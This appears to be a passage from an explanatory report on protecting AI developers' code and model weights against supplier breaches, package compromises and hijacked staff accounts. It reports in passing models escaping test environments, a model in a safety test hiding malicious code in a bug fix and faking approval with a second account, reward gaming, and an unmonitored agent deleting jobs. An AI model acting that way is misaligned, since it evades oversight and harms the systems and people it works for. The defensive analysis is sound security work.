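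It is probably also worth keeping the agent that reads internal code away from outside email and web pages, because attackers can plant instructions there most easily and most of them would want the code. The drawback is that when a customer reports a bug by email, an engineer has to read the email and write the agent's instructions for fixing it.

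## What can vendor review and software-package controls catch?

Vendor review means checking a supplier's security before and while using the supplier. It is supposed to make breaches less likely, but an outsider can learn only a limited amount about a supplier's security from documents. Reviews are better at finding unneeded connections and at settling in advance what happens after a breach. Free software packages usually come with no contract, so developers rely mostly on rules about which versions their machines can install.

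### From inventory to exit

A review starts with a list of suppliers. The finance department knows only the ones the company pays, so the security team has to add services that accept staff logins, apps that staff have connected, and outside firms whose employees hold accounts.

The team then ranks suppliers by what an attacker who controlled each one could reach. Price is a poor substitute, even though the figures already exist, because a public forum can be cheap and still lead to internal code, as OpenAI's did.

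Suppliers near the top of the list should provide evidence such as an auditor's report, recent test results, how long they usually take to install security fixes, and the names of their own suppliers. A questionnaire is enough for the rest. The supplier wants the sale, so its answers are most useful as a written promise that the developer can hold it to later.

Testing the connection to a supplier's service is probably the most useful step. The security team can create a test employee account, sign in to the service, and check that every other service rejects the resulting token. If Hacktron is right that the flaw was in OpenAI's identity infrastructure, this test might have found it without anyone hijacking the forum. Anthropic could have found its contractor problem even more easily, because a monthly test request from an ordinary contractor's account should have revealed that the biological-weapons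 filters were off.

The contract should set a deadline for telling the developer about a breach and another for handing over the affected data. OpenAI says Mixpanel told it about the investigation but did not share the affected records until 16 days after discovering the attack. A clause requiring only a warning would have left OpenAI unsure whom to notify. The contract should also give the developer access to logs of staff logins and data exports, let it test the supplier's security, and require the supplier to impose the same terms on its subcontractors. Very large suppliers may refuse all these terms, but the developer can still give them less access.

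It makes sense to recheck a supplier once a year and whenever it gets new permissions, a new owner or a new product. When the relationship ends, the developer should cancel tokens and keys, close accounts, remove the supplier's code from its websites and get written confirmation that the supplier has deleted its data. OpenAI dropped Mixpanel after the breach, but that couldn't recover records the attacker had already copied.

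Here is how the review might look for three kinds of supplier:

| Step | Forum host | Sales tool | Data-labelling contractor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it could reach | Tokens of staff who sign in | Customer records and any connected chat or email | Models, project names and contractors' accounts |
| Evidence to ask for | How fast it installs fixes, and whether it isolates uploaded files | An audit report that covers this product, and a list of its own suppliers | How it vets workers, and what software handles the data |
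| Connection test | Try a forum token at other services | Try to read data that the tool doesn't need | Try to reach a model outside the assigned task |
| Most important contract term | Notice of a break-in within hours | Logs of every export | The right to inspect and test |
| At the end | Remove it from the identity provider | Cancel its tokens and have it delete its copies | Close every worker's account and cancel shared keys |

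### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 attest

Suppliers often answer a request for evidence with a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion of a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* explains that US state law reserves this work for licensed accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year.

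arc42's *SOC 2* points out that SOC 2 does not lead to a certificate, so a supplier that calls itself "SOC 2 certified" is using the term loosely. ISO 27001 certification means that a company has a system for identifying security risks, choosing controls and reviewing the results, but two certified companies may have chosen quite different controls.

Neither document says that a supplier is free of flaws or that a customer has connected to it safely. A SOC 2 auditor could examine a forum host thoroughly and have no reason to check which other systems a customer's tokens can access. The Journal of Accountancy also warns that a customer who gets a report is still responsible for the risk.

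*The Delve Scandal*, a law firm article on Mondaq, suggests asking whether a supplier's audit report covers the service the customer will use, when the testing took place, what has changed since, and whether the auditor was independent. Scope is easy to overlook because a supplier can have an excellent report on one product and sell the customer a different one.

### The allegations against Delve

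Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for these audits. In March 2026 an anonymous writer who worked for one of its customers accused it of supplying made-up evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place (deepdelver, *Delve*, 2026). The post also alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions and that audit firms signed them without a genuine check. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the investigation found that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical.

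Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies this. It says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the reports, that the prefilled minutes are templates for customers to edit, and that reports based on the same standards naturally resemble each other. Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later apologized to customers for falling short of the company's own standard. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, he offers free repeat audits and says Delve has removed some audit firms and halted automation that touches audit work. He also says an attacker bought the product under false pretences, stole data and used that data in a smear campaign.

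Templates could explain a lot of identical wording, but they are a weaker explanation if the tests and sample sizes match too. The AICPA, the accountants' body that sets SOC 2 standards, tells the people who review auditors' work to look for such matches. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* says engagements with identical risk assessments, samples and tests do not meet professional standards. Kaushik's claim of theft, even if true, doesn't show that the documents are false. He says the leaked audit-tracking spreadsheet is Delve's, though he disputes the posts' interpretation of it.

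No public finding has settled the dispute. The AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it doesn't name.

Some of the most useful details in the post don't depend on whether Delve committed fraud. The author says their company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them. They also say Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 while adding ISO 27001 and 200 hours of security testing. Even if both audits had cost nothing, the new price would pay only $30 an hour for the testing. A startup might sell at a loss to win customers, but a buyer who saw that price would have good reason to ask what the testing involved.

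Auditors had raised a similar concern before the post appeared. In February, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* quoted audit partner Sean Linton's warning that speed may come at the expense of quality and objectivity. Established auditors, however, have a commercial reason to dislike fast, cheap competitors.

LiteLLM, the free tool whose compromise exposed the data company Mercor, had obtained two security certifications through Delve, according to DigitalToday, which cites TechCrunch. LiteLLM's enterprise page advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, TechInformed reports. Days after the malware attack, LiteLLM said it would switch from Delve to its rival Vanta and choose its own independent auditor. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announces that it has finished this process.

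The evidence falls well short of supporting an allegation, repeated by Tom's Hardware, that LiteLLM was breached because of fake compliance credentials from Delve. A worthless audit report can hide a weakness but doesn't create one, and nobody has shown that an honest audit would have found the weakness the attackers used. The malware was in LiteLLM's free version, while the company advertised its reports to enterprise customers, so a reviewer would have needed to ask whether the audit covered how LiteLLM published the free package.

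The AICPA's guidance suggests that reviewers compare about five SOC 2 engagements from one audit firm, and AI developers can do the same with their suppliers' reports. A developer with fifty suppliers probably already has several reports from the same auditor. If the tests in them are identical, the developer should ask for better evidence.

### How much a security score can tell a buyer

Some firms sell security ratings based on what they can see of a company from outside, and many buyers score vendors on their questionnaire answers. Before relying on either kind of score, a buyer should ask what share of the companies that were later breached had scored badly, and what share of the companies that weren't breached had also scored badly. The first figure alone isn't enough, because it could be high simply because nearly every company scores badly.

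In the earlier example, each of fifty services has a 10% yearly chance of a breach. If a score flags 60% of the suppliers that will be breached and 20% of the rest (both rates are invented), it flags 12 suppliers on average, and only three of those are breached. Another two breaches come from suppliers it didn't flag.

If the developer dropped all 12 flagged suppliers without replacing them, the yearly risk to its staff accounts would fall from 18.5% to about 12.7%. Halving the chance of the shared sign-in flaw instead would cut the risk to 9.2% and let the developer keep every supplier. Scores are a reasonable way to choose which suppliers to examine first, but a high score is a poor reason to give a supplier more access.

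### What a review misses

No questionnaire would have revealed the image flaw in OpenAI's forum software, because the supplier, Discourse, apparently didn't know about it. Reviewers can ask how quickly a supplier installs fixes, but this fix wasn't labeled as a security fix. At most, they could have asked whether Discourse isolated the software that opens uploaded pictures.

Suppliers' own suppliers are also hard to identify. An attack linked to LiteLLM exposed Mercor, whose customers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). A developer with fifty suppliers, each with thirty of its own, could depend indirectly on as many as 1,500 companies and packages. It can't review them all, but it can ask its most sensitive suppliers which outside software handles its data.

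Vendor review misses tools that staff adopt on their own. According to Context AI's *Security Update*, the AI agents in its consumer product could act in users' other applications through another company's service. An employee who signed up and used that feature would have brought in two unreviewed suppliers. Blocking unapproved connections protects against this better than improving the vendor questionnaire, because blocking works even when nobody tells the security team about the tool.

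### Should bug bounties cover suppliers?

When a developer excludes suppliers from its bounty programme, as OpenAI did with its forum, researchers have to stop at the developer's own systems. Nobody is then paid for finding attack chains that cross between a supplier and the developer, even though attackers can start with whichever company is weakest.

The main legal objection is that a developer generally can't authorise anyone to break into a computer it doesn't own. Many computer crime laws depend on the owner's permission, so a promise from OpenAI not to sue would give a researcher little protection against Discourse or a prosecutor. The supplier's other customers haven't agreed to the testing either, and their data may be on the same servers.

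A popular supplier could also receive the same report through many customers' programmes, and the developer might pay for a report of a flaw it cannot fix. Such testing can quickly lead to a dispute, as it did between Cathedral and Anthropic.

A blanket extension to all suppliers therefore seems unwise, but developers have better choices than excluding them:

- If a supplier has its own bounty programme, the developer can add to the reward when a flaw there threatens staff accounts.
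- If the supplier agrees in writing, the developer can list a separate test copy of the supplier's service as a permitted target.
- The developer can build a mock supplier that accepts logins from test employees, give researchers full control of it, and pay for anything they reach from there.

The mock supplier looks especially promising because researchers could have used it to look for OpenAI's sign-in flaw without touching Discourse's servers, and because it is designed on the assumption that a supplier will be breached. But it has to use the same sign-in settings as real suppliers, and it can't reveal flaws in those suppliers' software.

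### Pinned versions and isolated builds

A program may depend on hundreds of packages, and many installation tools fetch the newest compatible version by default. Pinning restricts the tool to one exact version. Adding a hash, a fingerprint of the package's contents, makes the tool reject an altered file. Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026) recommends both. Failure to pin contributed to the Axios incident at OpenAI.

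Pinning only postpones the risk, because engineers have to update eventually. If they update during an attack, they pin the malicious version and its fingerprint.

Isolation limits what a bad package can reach. OpenAI could make its signing process safer by building the application in one job that holds no secrets, then signing it in another that runs no outside code. This would protect the signing certificate, but the second job could still sign an application that contains malware.

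The TanStack malware used an install script, which runs as soon as someone installs a package. GitHub, which runs the npm package registry, is turning these scripts off by default in npm version 12. Some popular packages need them, so users can approve individual scripts. Malware can still run later, when a program uses the package.

### Why provenance passed the TanStack releases

A signature on a package proves that the holder of a particular key or identity signed it. A provenance record also identifies the system that built the package, the code repository it was built from, and the automated job that ran the build. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard that sets levels for how far users can trust these records.

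The TanStack attackers got their code into the project's genuine release process by tampering with stored files that it reused, then published under that process's identity. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the build records correctly named the repository, the job and the build system, so a user who checked all three would have found nothing wrong.

Some press reports said the packages met SLSA's Level 3. The SLSA project says npm's built-in records meet only Level 2, which requires a hosted build system and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires the system to isolate builds, so that one can't tamper with files another will use, and to keep signing secrets out of the builds' reach. The project is defending its own standard when it says Level 3 would have blocked this route, but its argument is convincing because the attackers needed to tamper with another build's files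 and reach signing secrets.

Level 3 doesn't check whether the original source code is malicious, and it moves trust from each project to whoever runs the build system. On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by using a shared build recipe, which makes the people who control that recipe a more attractive target.

An AI developer can't force an open-source project to change how it builds packages, but it could rebuild the few packages that run near model weights or signing keys from source on its own isolated machines. That would have avoided TanStack's tampered files, but doing it for every package would be expensive.

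### What a waiting period would have caught

A minimum release age, or cooldown, makes the installation tool ignore any version published too recently, which gives other people time to find malware in a new release and have it removed. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), outsiders spotted the TanStack releases in roughly 20 minutes, so a one-day wait would very likely have kept them out. The same wait would have kept out the malicious Axios versions.

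*A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructed 41 malicious releases, which had stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and tested which rules would have stopped them. It also tested a rule in pnpm, another installation tool, that rejects a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than an earlier release's.

| Rule | Malicious releases stopped, out of 41 |
| --- | --- |
| Wait one day | 36 |
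| Wait seven days | 40 |
| Reject weaker evidence than any earlier release had | 17 |
| Wait one day and reject weaker evidence | 41 |

The evidence rule and the one-day wait worked well together because the rule caught all five releases that outlasted the wait. The rule would probably have missed the TanStack releases, which carried the project's normal signed records, a type of signature that none of the 41 had. Checking the publisher's name was even less useful. It passed all 21 malicious npm releases whose publisher the study identified, because the attackers had used previous publishers' accounts.

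These figures probably overstate somewhat how well waiting periods work, because a study can include only malware that somebody found. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites an earlier count by William Woodruff, in which eight of ten attacks had a window of less than a week, but that count has the same limitation. Luck also helped expose the TanStack malware, which broke the project's automated tests. TanStack acknowledged that it could otherwise have gone unnoticed for far longer. An attacker who expects a seven-day wait could write malware that does nothing for two weeks.

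Researchers and scanners can find malware in new packages, as victims can. Researchers found the TanStack releases, and scanners can examine a package before anyone uses it. This partly answers the objection in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait to install new releases benefit from others who install first and get hurt. However, Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* says scanners detect malware only when they have rules for the signs it leaves. Datadog makes such tools, so it has little reason to exaggerate their weaknesses.

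### When waiting delays an urgent fix

A waiting period also delays security fixes unless they are exempt. In July 2026 GitHub introduced a default three-day wait in Dependabot, its tool for proposing package updates, but let security updates through immediately. Three days looks like a sensible default, since the malicious releases in the study stayed online for at most 2.5 days where the duration is known.

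The exception works only if someone has identified the update as a security fix. The libheif fix wasn't labeled as one, so an automatic exception would have missed it. A few days' delay would have made little difference in that case, because Debian had gone without the fix for months. But the same delay could matter a great deal when attackers can turn a newly published fix into a working attack within hours.

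The right wait before installing a new release therefore depends on the machine. In the study, lengthening the wait from one day to seven stopped four more malicious releases but delayed unlabelled fixes by six more days. The longer wait suits engineers' laptops and signing jobs, which hold valuable credentials and don't usually accept files from strangers. A public server that opens uploaded pictures needs fixes sooner, so its operators might wait a day and let a second engineer approve urgent exceptions.

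Developers also have to set the delay in a tool that covers manual installs. Dependabot only proposes updates, so an engineer can bypass its delay by installing a package by hand. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) notes that npm, pnpm and several other installation tools now have waiting periods that cover manual installs too.

### Two devices without the settings

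When the TanStack malware reached two employees' devices, OpenAI was still rolling out protections that included a minimum release age for packages and software to check their provenance. Outsiders spotted the malware so quickly that the minimum release age would plausibly have blocked the download. A provenance check alone would probably have approved the packages.

Partial rollouts protect less than their percentages suggest, because an attacker may need only one device. Suppose a developer has 2,000 engineers, and during an attack each unprotected device has an independent 1% chance of installing the bad package. (These numbers are invented too.)

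| Devices with the setting | Expected number infected | Chance that at least one is infected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | Nearly 100% |
| 50% | 10 | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 2 | 87% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |

If the controls cover 90% of devices, the developer will have far fewer infected devices to clean up, but it will probably still have an intruder. Most of the reduction in the chance of having any infection comes from covering the last few devices, which are often the hardest to reach because they belong to contractors, people on leave or engineers with unusual set-ups.

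A developer can avoid some of this by making every device download packages through one internal server that enforces the wait. One change then covers everyone, and the team can reverse it quickly if it stops people from working. The developer also has to block direct downloads from the public registry, or an engineer in a hurry will bypass the server. Until it can do that, it can refuse access to sensitive repositories from any device that lacks the setting. Engineers still waiting for the update would temporarily lose some access, but malware on their machines couldn't use their accounts to open those repositories.

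## What protects the models after a staff account has been taken?

Supplier controls sometimes fail, so a developer has to plan for an attacker who already holds a working staff session. If the session belongs to an infrastructure engineer who logged in with a hardware key an hour ago, every ordinary service treats the attacker as that engineer. To steal model weights, the attacker still has to get permission to read them, reach a machine that holds them, and move a very large amount of data out of the company before anyone stops the transfer.

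Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) has the most detailed public list of controls between a stolen staff account and the models, with ten entries. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are briefer. All three mention stopping one person from getting access alone and restricting the data that leaves, but Google says only that a higher security level "may include" these measures, so it isn't clear which are in place. Anthropic listed the same ten controls again in August. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which, so outsiders can't tell which controls have known gaps.

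### What the account can open

Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions its user's job requires. An engineer who maintains the network may never need to read model weights, so their account shouldn't be able to. The developer can give people who occasionally need the weights temporary access that starts when a task requires it and expires automatically.

Suppose 200 engineers each need weights for two hours a week. If they all have permanent access, an attacker who takes over any of their accounts can read weights at once. With temporary access limited to those hours, only two or three accounts can read weights at any moment, on average. An attacker could wait for the engineer's next approved period, but Anthropic requires users of privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour, which would usually end a stolen session first.

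Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company has reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that contain weights or customer data, but doesn't give numbers. This was part of a wider security effort that began in April, for which Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new features.

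Access to the weights is harder to restrict for programs than for people. The software that answers customers' questions has to read the weights at all hours and can't wait for someone to approve each use. So a few accounts will keep permanent access, and their safety depends on who can change the programs that use them.

### Between the laptop and the weights

Engineers use their everyday laptops to open email, visit websites and install packages, and any of these can bring in malware. A hardened workstation is a separate machine used only for sensitive work and for none of those tasks. If malware gets onto the laptop, the attacker still doesn't control the machine that can reach the model weights.

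Anthropic's ten controls provide some of the same protection as a separate machine, although they don't mention one. Only approved, company-managed devices can log in to systems that contain weights, and only approved software can run on employees' devices. Anthropic also rejects operations on sensitive resources requested from outside approved network locations. A token copied to the attacker's computer should therefore fail. An attacker who operates the engineer's laptop remotely could still pass the device and location checks, which is the main reason to have a separate workstation as well.

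Network segmentation divides a company's systems into sections with few connections between them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes controls designed so that breaking into one workload, or one service that supports it, doesn't by itself give an attacker access to the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI also removed some shared services, because an attacker can use a service shared by several sections to move between them. Anthropic requires internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate, so an attacker gains less from just being inside the network.

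OpenAI made its changes after its models escaped from a test environment. The same barriers also restrict a human intruder, though they won't necessarily stop a skilled one. AISI's Zero Energy network was also segmented, and GPT-6.2 Astra got through it in every run, but nobody was watching for intruders. Segmentation helps most when someone can use the delay it causes to notice the attack.

### How two-party control works

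Under two-party control, a request for sensitive access takes effect only when a second person approves it. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) compares this to a vault that needs two people with two keys, and recommends it for every system used to develop, train, host or run frontier models.

Anthropic described its own system for weights in 2025:

1. The employee logs in with a physical security key.
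2. The employee gives a reason for needing access.
3. A second person authorises the request when it is made.
4. The employee gets access for a limited period, after which it expires automatically.

The first step should stop an attacker who has only a copied session, because the attacker can't touch the engineer's key. An attacker who tricks the engineer into touching it still needs a reason that a colleague will believe. The third step prevents the attacker from using an old approval, and the fourth limits how long an approval given by mistake is useful.

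An attacker on the engineer's machine could wait for a colleague to approve a genuine request, then use the access at the same time as the engineer, even if the colleague did nothing wrong. To limit this, each approval should cover only the files needed for the task and, where possible, let the engineer run a model without being able to copy its weights.

### When the approver is in a hurry

Approvers can get into the habit of saying yes, as users of Claude Code do with its permission requests. Anthropic's February report says its employees' review of those requests seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Approvers may be more careful with requests for model weights, which are rarer and more serious, but they could still develop the same habit.

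An attacker who can ask several approvers in turn is more likely to get a false request accepted. If each approver has a 10% chance of accepting it without checking, the chance that at least one accepts is 41% with five approvers and 65% with ten. A developer can prevent repeated attempts by having the system choose the approver and by treating a refusal as a security alert that blocks further requests.

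Approvers also need a way to check that the request is real. It's better to phone the engineer or ask in person than to send a chat message, because the attacker may be reading the engineer's chat. The security team can occasionally send fake requests as a drill to see how often approvers notice them.

### When one supplier exposes both accounts

Two-party control is much weaker if the attacker can take over the second account in the same way as the first. Suppose 20 employees can approve each other's requests, and a breach at a supplier gives the attacker a 10% chance of getting each account. If the accounts are independent, the chance of getting one particular pair is 1%. But the attacker can use any two of the 20 accounts, and the chance of getting at least two is about 61%.

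In July 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 with its normal safeguards removed and internet access allowed. According to ai.rud.is, the model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by hiding it in a real bug fix, then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved.

The best defence is to require both people to touch their hardware keys for each request, because an attacker who has stolen both their sessions still doesn't have the keys. The approval system has to check the keys' signatures itself. If it relies on the identity provider to confirm that both people have just logged in, one flaw in the identity provider could defeat both checks. Approvers can also approve requests with a separate identity that no supplier accepts.

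### When an administrator can change the rule

An attacker who takes over the account of someone who maintains the approval system might add a new approver, exempt a group from approval or extend the access period. An administrator of the storage system might be able to grant access to the weights directly, without using the approval system.

Changes to the rule and to the storage permissions therefore need two-party control too. The developer can also delay such changes by a day, notify every approver, and record the changes in a system where the administrator can't delete logs. It can keep an emergency account that works only with two people's keys.

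Encryption can add another check if different administrators control the storage and the decryption keys, because an attacker who takes over only one of their accounts can't read the weights. OpenAI says it encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, and requires more than one person to approve access to them.

Exceptions can weaken the rule without anyone changing it. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls as remaining work. Some exceptions are probably unavoidable, but each needs an owner and an expiry date, because a forgotten one may let an attacker reach the models with a single account.

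### Why data limits protect weights better than code

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold its weights. A large model's weights take up several terabytes, so a low limit makes them slow to steal. The sizes and speeds in this table are illustrative:

| What the attacker copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
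| Model weights | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| Source code | 10 gigabytes | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| A file of passwords and keys | 1 megabyte | Under a second | Under a second |

At the faster speed, an attacker could copy the weights overnight. At the slower speed, copying them would take 18.5 days, which gives the developer time to notice, but the attacker could still copy the code in an afternoon. To make the code take 18.5 days as well, the developer would have to cut the limit to 50 kilobits per second, about the speed of a dial-up modem, and no practical limit would protect something as small as a password.

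The bandwidth limit has to apply to the whole environment's combined outbound traffic. If 100 machines can each send 10 megabits per second, together they can send 1 gigabit per second, and attackers could again copy out the weights in 4.4 hours. Attackers might also copy the weights to another cloud storage account, so Anthropic separately blocks anyone from writing them to storage outside its security perimeter.

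Customers' traffic is a harder problem. A popular service producing a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, would send 32 megabits per second, so a limit of 10 megabits per second would cut customers off. An attacker who could disguise weights as answers at the full rate would need under six days to steal them. In the October update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic says it has built a prototype that checks whether outputs came from a particular set of weights. It is meant to detect tampering with the model's answers, but a check like this should also make disguised data easier to spot.

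A stronger measure is to block every outbound connection that the developer hasn't approved. Anthropic now does this by default on its computing clusters, and OpenAI restricts outbound traffic by default where its models run. Disconnecting the network completely would be stronger still. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow people down, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

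Anthropic called its speed limits preliminary when it announced them in 2025. The February list doesn't include the actual limits, and their usefulness depends heavily on how low they are.

### Changing a model without copying it

Data limits don't help against an attacker who wants to change a model. An attacker with write access to the right repository might alter the training code, the training data, or the build process that turns code into running software. They might also alter a program that has permanent access to weights, and so avoid two-party control. Google's framework covers unauthorised modification of weights as well as theft.

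An Anthropic experiment gives some idea of what altered training could do. Models learn partly by practising on simulated tasks that reward success, and Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks that let it earn rewards by cheating. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic chose the 80 tasks for their flaws, so a few altered tasks among thousands of sound ones would probably have a weaker effect.

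Several controls make such changes harder, but each proves something fairly narrow:

| Control | What it proves | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed commit (a recorded code change with a digital signature) | Somebody with a particular key signed this exact change | Whether the key's owner meant to, and whether the change is safe |
| Mandatory review | A second account approved the change | Whether the reviewer understood it, and who was using the account |
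| Approval by the team that owns the code | Someone in that team's accounts approved it | A hijacked account in the team |
| Signed build | A particular build system produced this software | Harmful code that was already in the source |

A signature on a code change is stronger evidence of who made it if the signing key is stored in hardware and requires a physical touch to use. Some code hosts use their own key to sign changes made through their websites. That signature proves only that the host accepted someone's login, so an attacker with a stolen session can produce it too.

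Mandatory review is the control most likely to stop a hijacked account, because someone else has to read the change. An attacker might still get a harmless change approved and then add something to it. The safest rule is to cancel the approval after any edit, but engineers then have to review the same work repeatedly. Anthropic reduces this repeated work by using Claude to help re-check minor updates to changes that people have already approved. An attacker may then need to fool the AI reviewer.

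Reviewing training data is harder than reviewing code. When Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in April, it flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use. It also found that people had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms and left flawed tasks in training. Those flaws were accidental, and deliberately hidden ones would presumably be harder to catch.

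Unlike a theft, tampering with a training run is something a developer can sometimes undo. In February, Anthropic noticed signs that Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. A developer could do the same after tampering if it kept old copies and knew when the tampering began. Reliable records of who changed what, and when, are therefore useful even if review failed to catch the change.

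### How quickly detection has to work

To prevent a theft, the developer has to notice and respond before the attacker finishes copying the weights. If the attacker took three hours to reach the weights, the time the criminals needed in Anthropic's cloud takeover case, the developer would have about 7.4 hours in total if the weights were copied at 1 gigabit per second, or about 18.6 days at 10 megabits per second.

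Anthropic took two days to discover the Cathedral intrusion. An attacker could copy all the weights well before then at the faster speed, but would have only about 10% of them after two days at the slower one, and that portion is probably of little use without the rest. An attacker who went unnoticed for several weeks, as the contractors who reached Mythos Preview did, might copy all the weights even under the slow limit.

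OpenAI has published response times for a related problem, AI models doing something worrying during training or testing. When its monitoring finds such behavior, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the on-call teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it's a false alarm.

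An attacker copying at 10 megabits per second for an hour would get 0.2% of the weights, but 45% of the code. For code and passwords, detection will often come too late to prevent the loss, though the developer can still use it to identify which passwords and keys to replace. For staff sessions that can reach weights, it may be better to cut off suspicious activity automatically and ask the engineer about it afterwards. A false alarm would take perhaps half an hour of the engineer's time.

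These times start only when the monitoring detects something. ai.rud.is describes an incident at Anthropic in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The monitoring covered neither that agent nor the ones it started. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. An intruder who only copied files would have left no such damage. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its after-the-fact monitoring still doesn't cover all use of sensitive clusters. It aims by January 2027 to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for threats.

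Extra monitoring also produces more alerts than people can read. In February, Anthropic's automated check on Claude Code flagged about 10,000 items a week. Other models filtered and summarised them, and a researcher read roughly 20 full transcripts. Alerts about staff accounts need similar sorting, with those about access to model weights ranked first.

Decoys, often called honeypots, produce fewer false alarms. The security team might leave a fake password or a folder of fake model weights where an intruder would look. Employees have no reason to use either, so any use deserves immediate attention. If a store holds 20 keys, two of them decoys, a thief who tries five at random has a 45% chance of setting off an alarm. A thief who follows the engineer's normal habits may never touch a decoy, so decoys can only supplement other monitoring.

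Once the team confirms a takeover, it should end the account's sessions, cancel its pending approvals and stop its recent code changes from going live. It should also replace every password and key the account could read. The team needs a way to do all this without relying on the identity provider, because the attacker may have an administrator's account there.

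## What do security standards and laws require, and who checks?

Most security rules for AI developers concern model weights, so a developer can follow them and still lose internal code, staff messages or customer records through a supplier. The rules also let developers choose most of their own controls, and few outsiders see how well those controls work.

### RAND's five security levels

Developers often measure their security against a scale from RAND, an American research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) sorts attackers by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. It defines five security levels, each of which would probably stop the matching category of attacker.

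| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget up to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person for several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person for several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals for several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state groups on routine operations | 100 specialists for a year, with state resources | $10 million |
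| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists for years | $1 billion |

RAND's catalogue of attacks includes both stolen logins and supply-chain compromise. Its main advice is to keep model weights on a few closely watched systems, reduce the number of people who can read them, plan for insider threats, and hire outside teams to try to break in. These measures limit what an attacker can do with a hijacked staff account, whichever supplier the attacker came through. But RAND's security levels measure only how well a company protects its weights, so an attacker could still get from a forum to the code of a company with a high level.

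Hacktron's attack on OpenAI is hard to place on this scale. Three researchers did it in days and spent little on AI fees, which looks more like SL2 than SL3, but they were much more skilled than the person RAND describes at SL2. AI will probably make such mismatches more common, because it lets a small team do more with the same budget. But it doesn't give that team a state's ability to intercept communications, protect its hackers from prosecution or recruit an employee.

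RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The separate SL5 Task Force has since been working out what that level would involve. Developers have mostly used the lower levels. Google's September 2025 framework, for instance, recommended controls roughly in line with SL2 for models that could help people make biological weapons, and SL4 for models that could automate AI research.

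### What the developers promise

Anthropic used to write required controls into its policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called for regular reviews of suppliers' security and for strong logins, such as security keys, in highly sensitive interactions. For its more dangerous models, Anthropic added a stricter standard called ASL-3 and expected roughly 5–10% of employees to do security or closely related work.

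Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, calls lists of specific controls "overly rigid" for future models. It asks developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe, and leaves them to decide how. Anthropic still promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but its Risk Reports now describe hardware keys and hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts as current practice. The company says it will either keep to those descriptions or report noteworthy changes, usually in the next Risk Report. If it moved from hourly to daily logins, the public might not find out for six months, or at all if Anthropic didn't consider the change noteworthy.

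Rigid lists of requirements can go out of date. A list from 2024 might have required multi-factor login but not covered AI agents connected to a code host. But it is much easier for an outsider to check whether a company requires hardware keys than to judge whether its argument for safety is strong.

OpenAI's and Google's current frameworks are briefer than Anthropic's Risk Reports. OpenAI's earlier Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, listed supply-chain security and regular outside audits. The security goal in xAI's 2025 framework was to stop a motivated thief without state backing, which is similar to Anthropic's goal.

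Anthropic's clearest recent demands on suppliers came after an accident. In July it disclosed that Claude models had got into real computer systems from an outside company's test environment, which somebody had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to:

- run the tests in a sealed environment, with no internet access by default
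- keep the keys that give access to the model outside that environment
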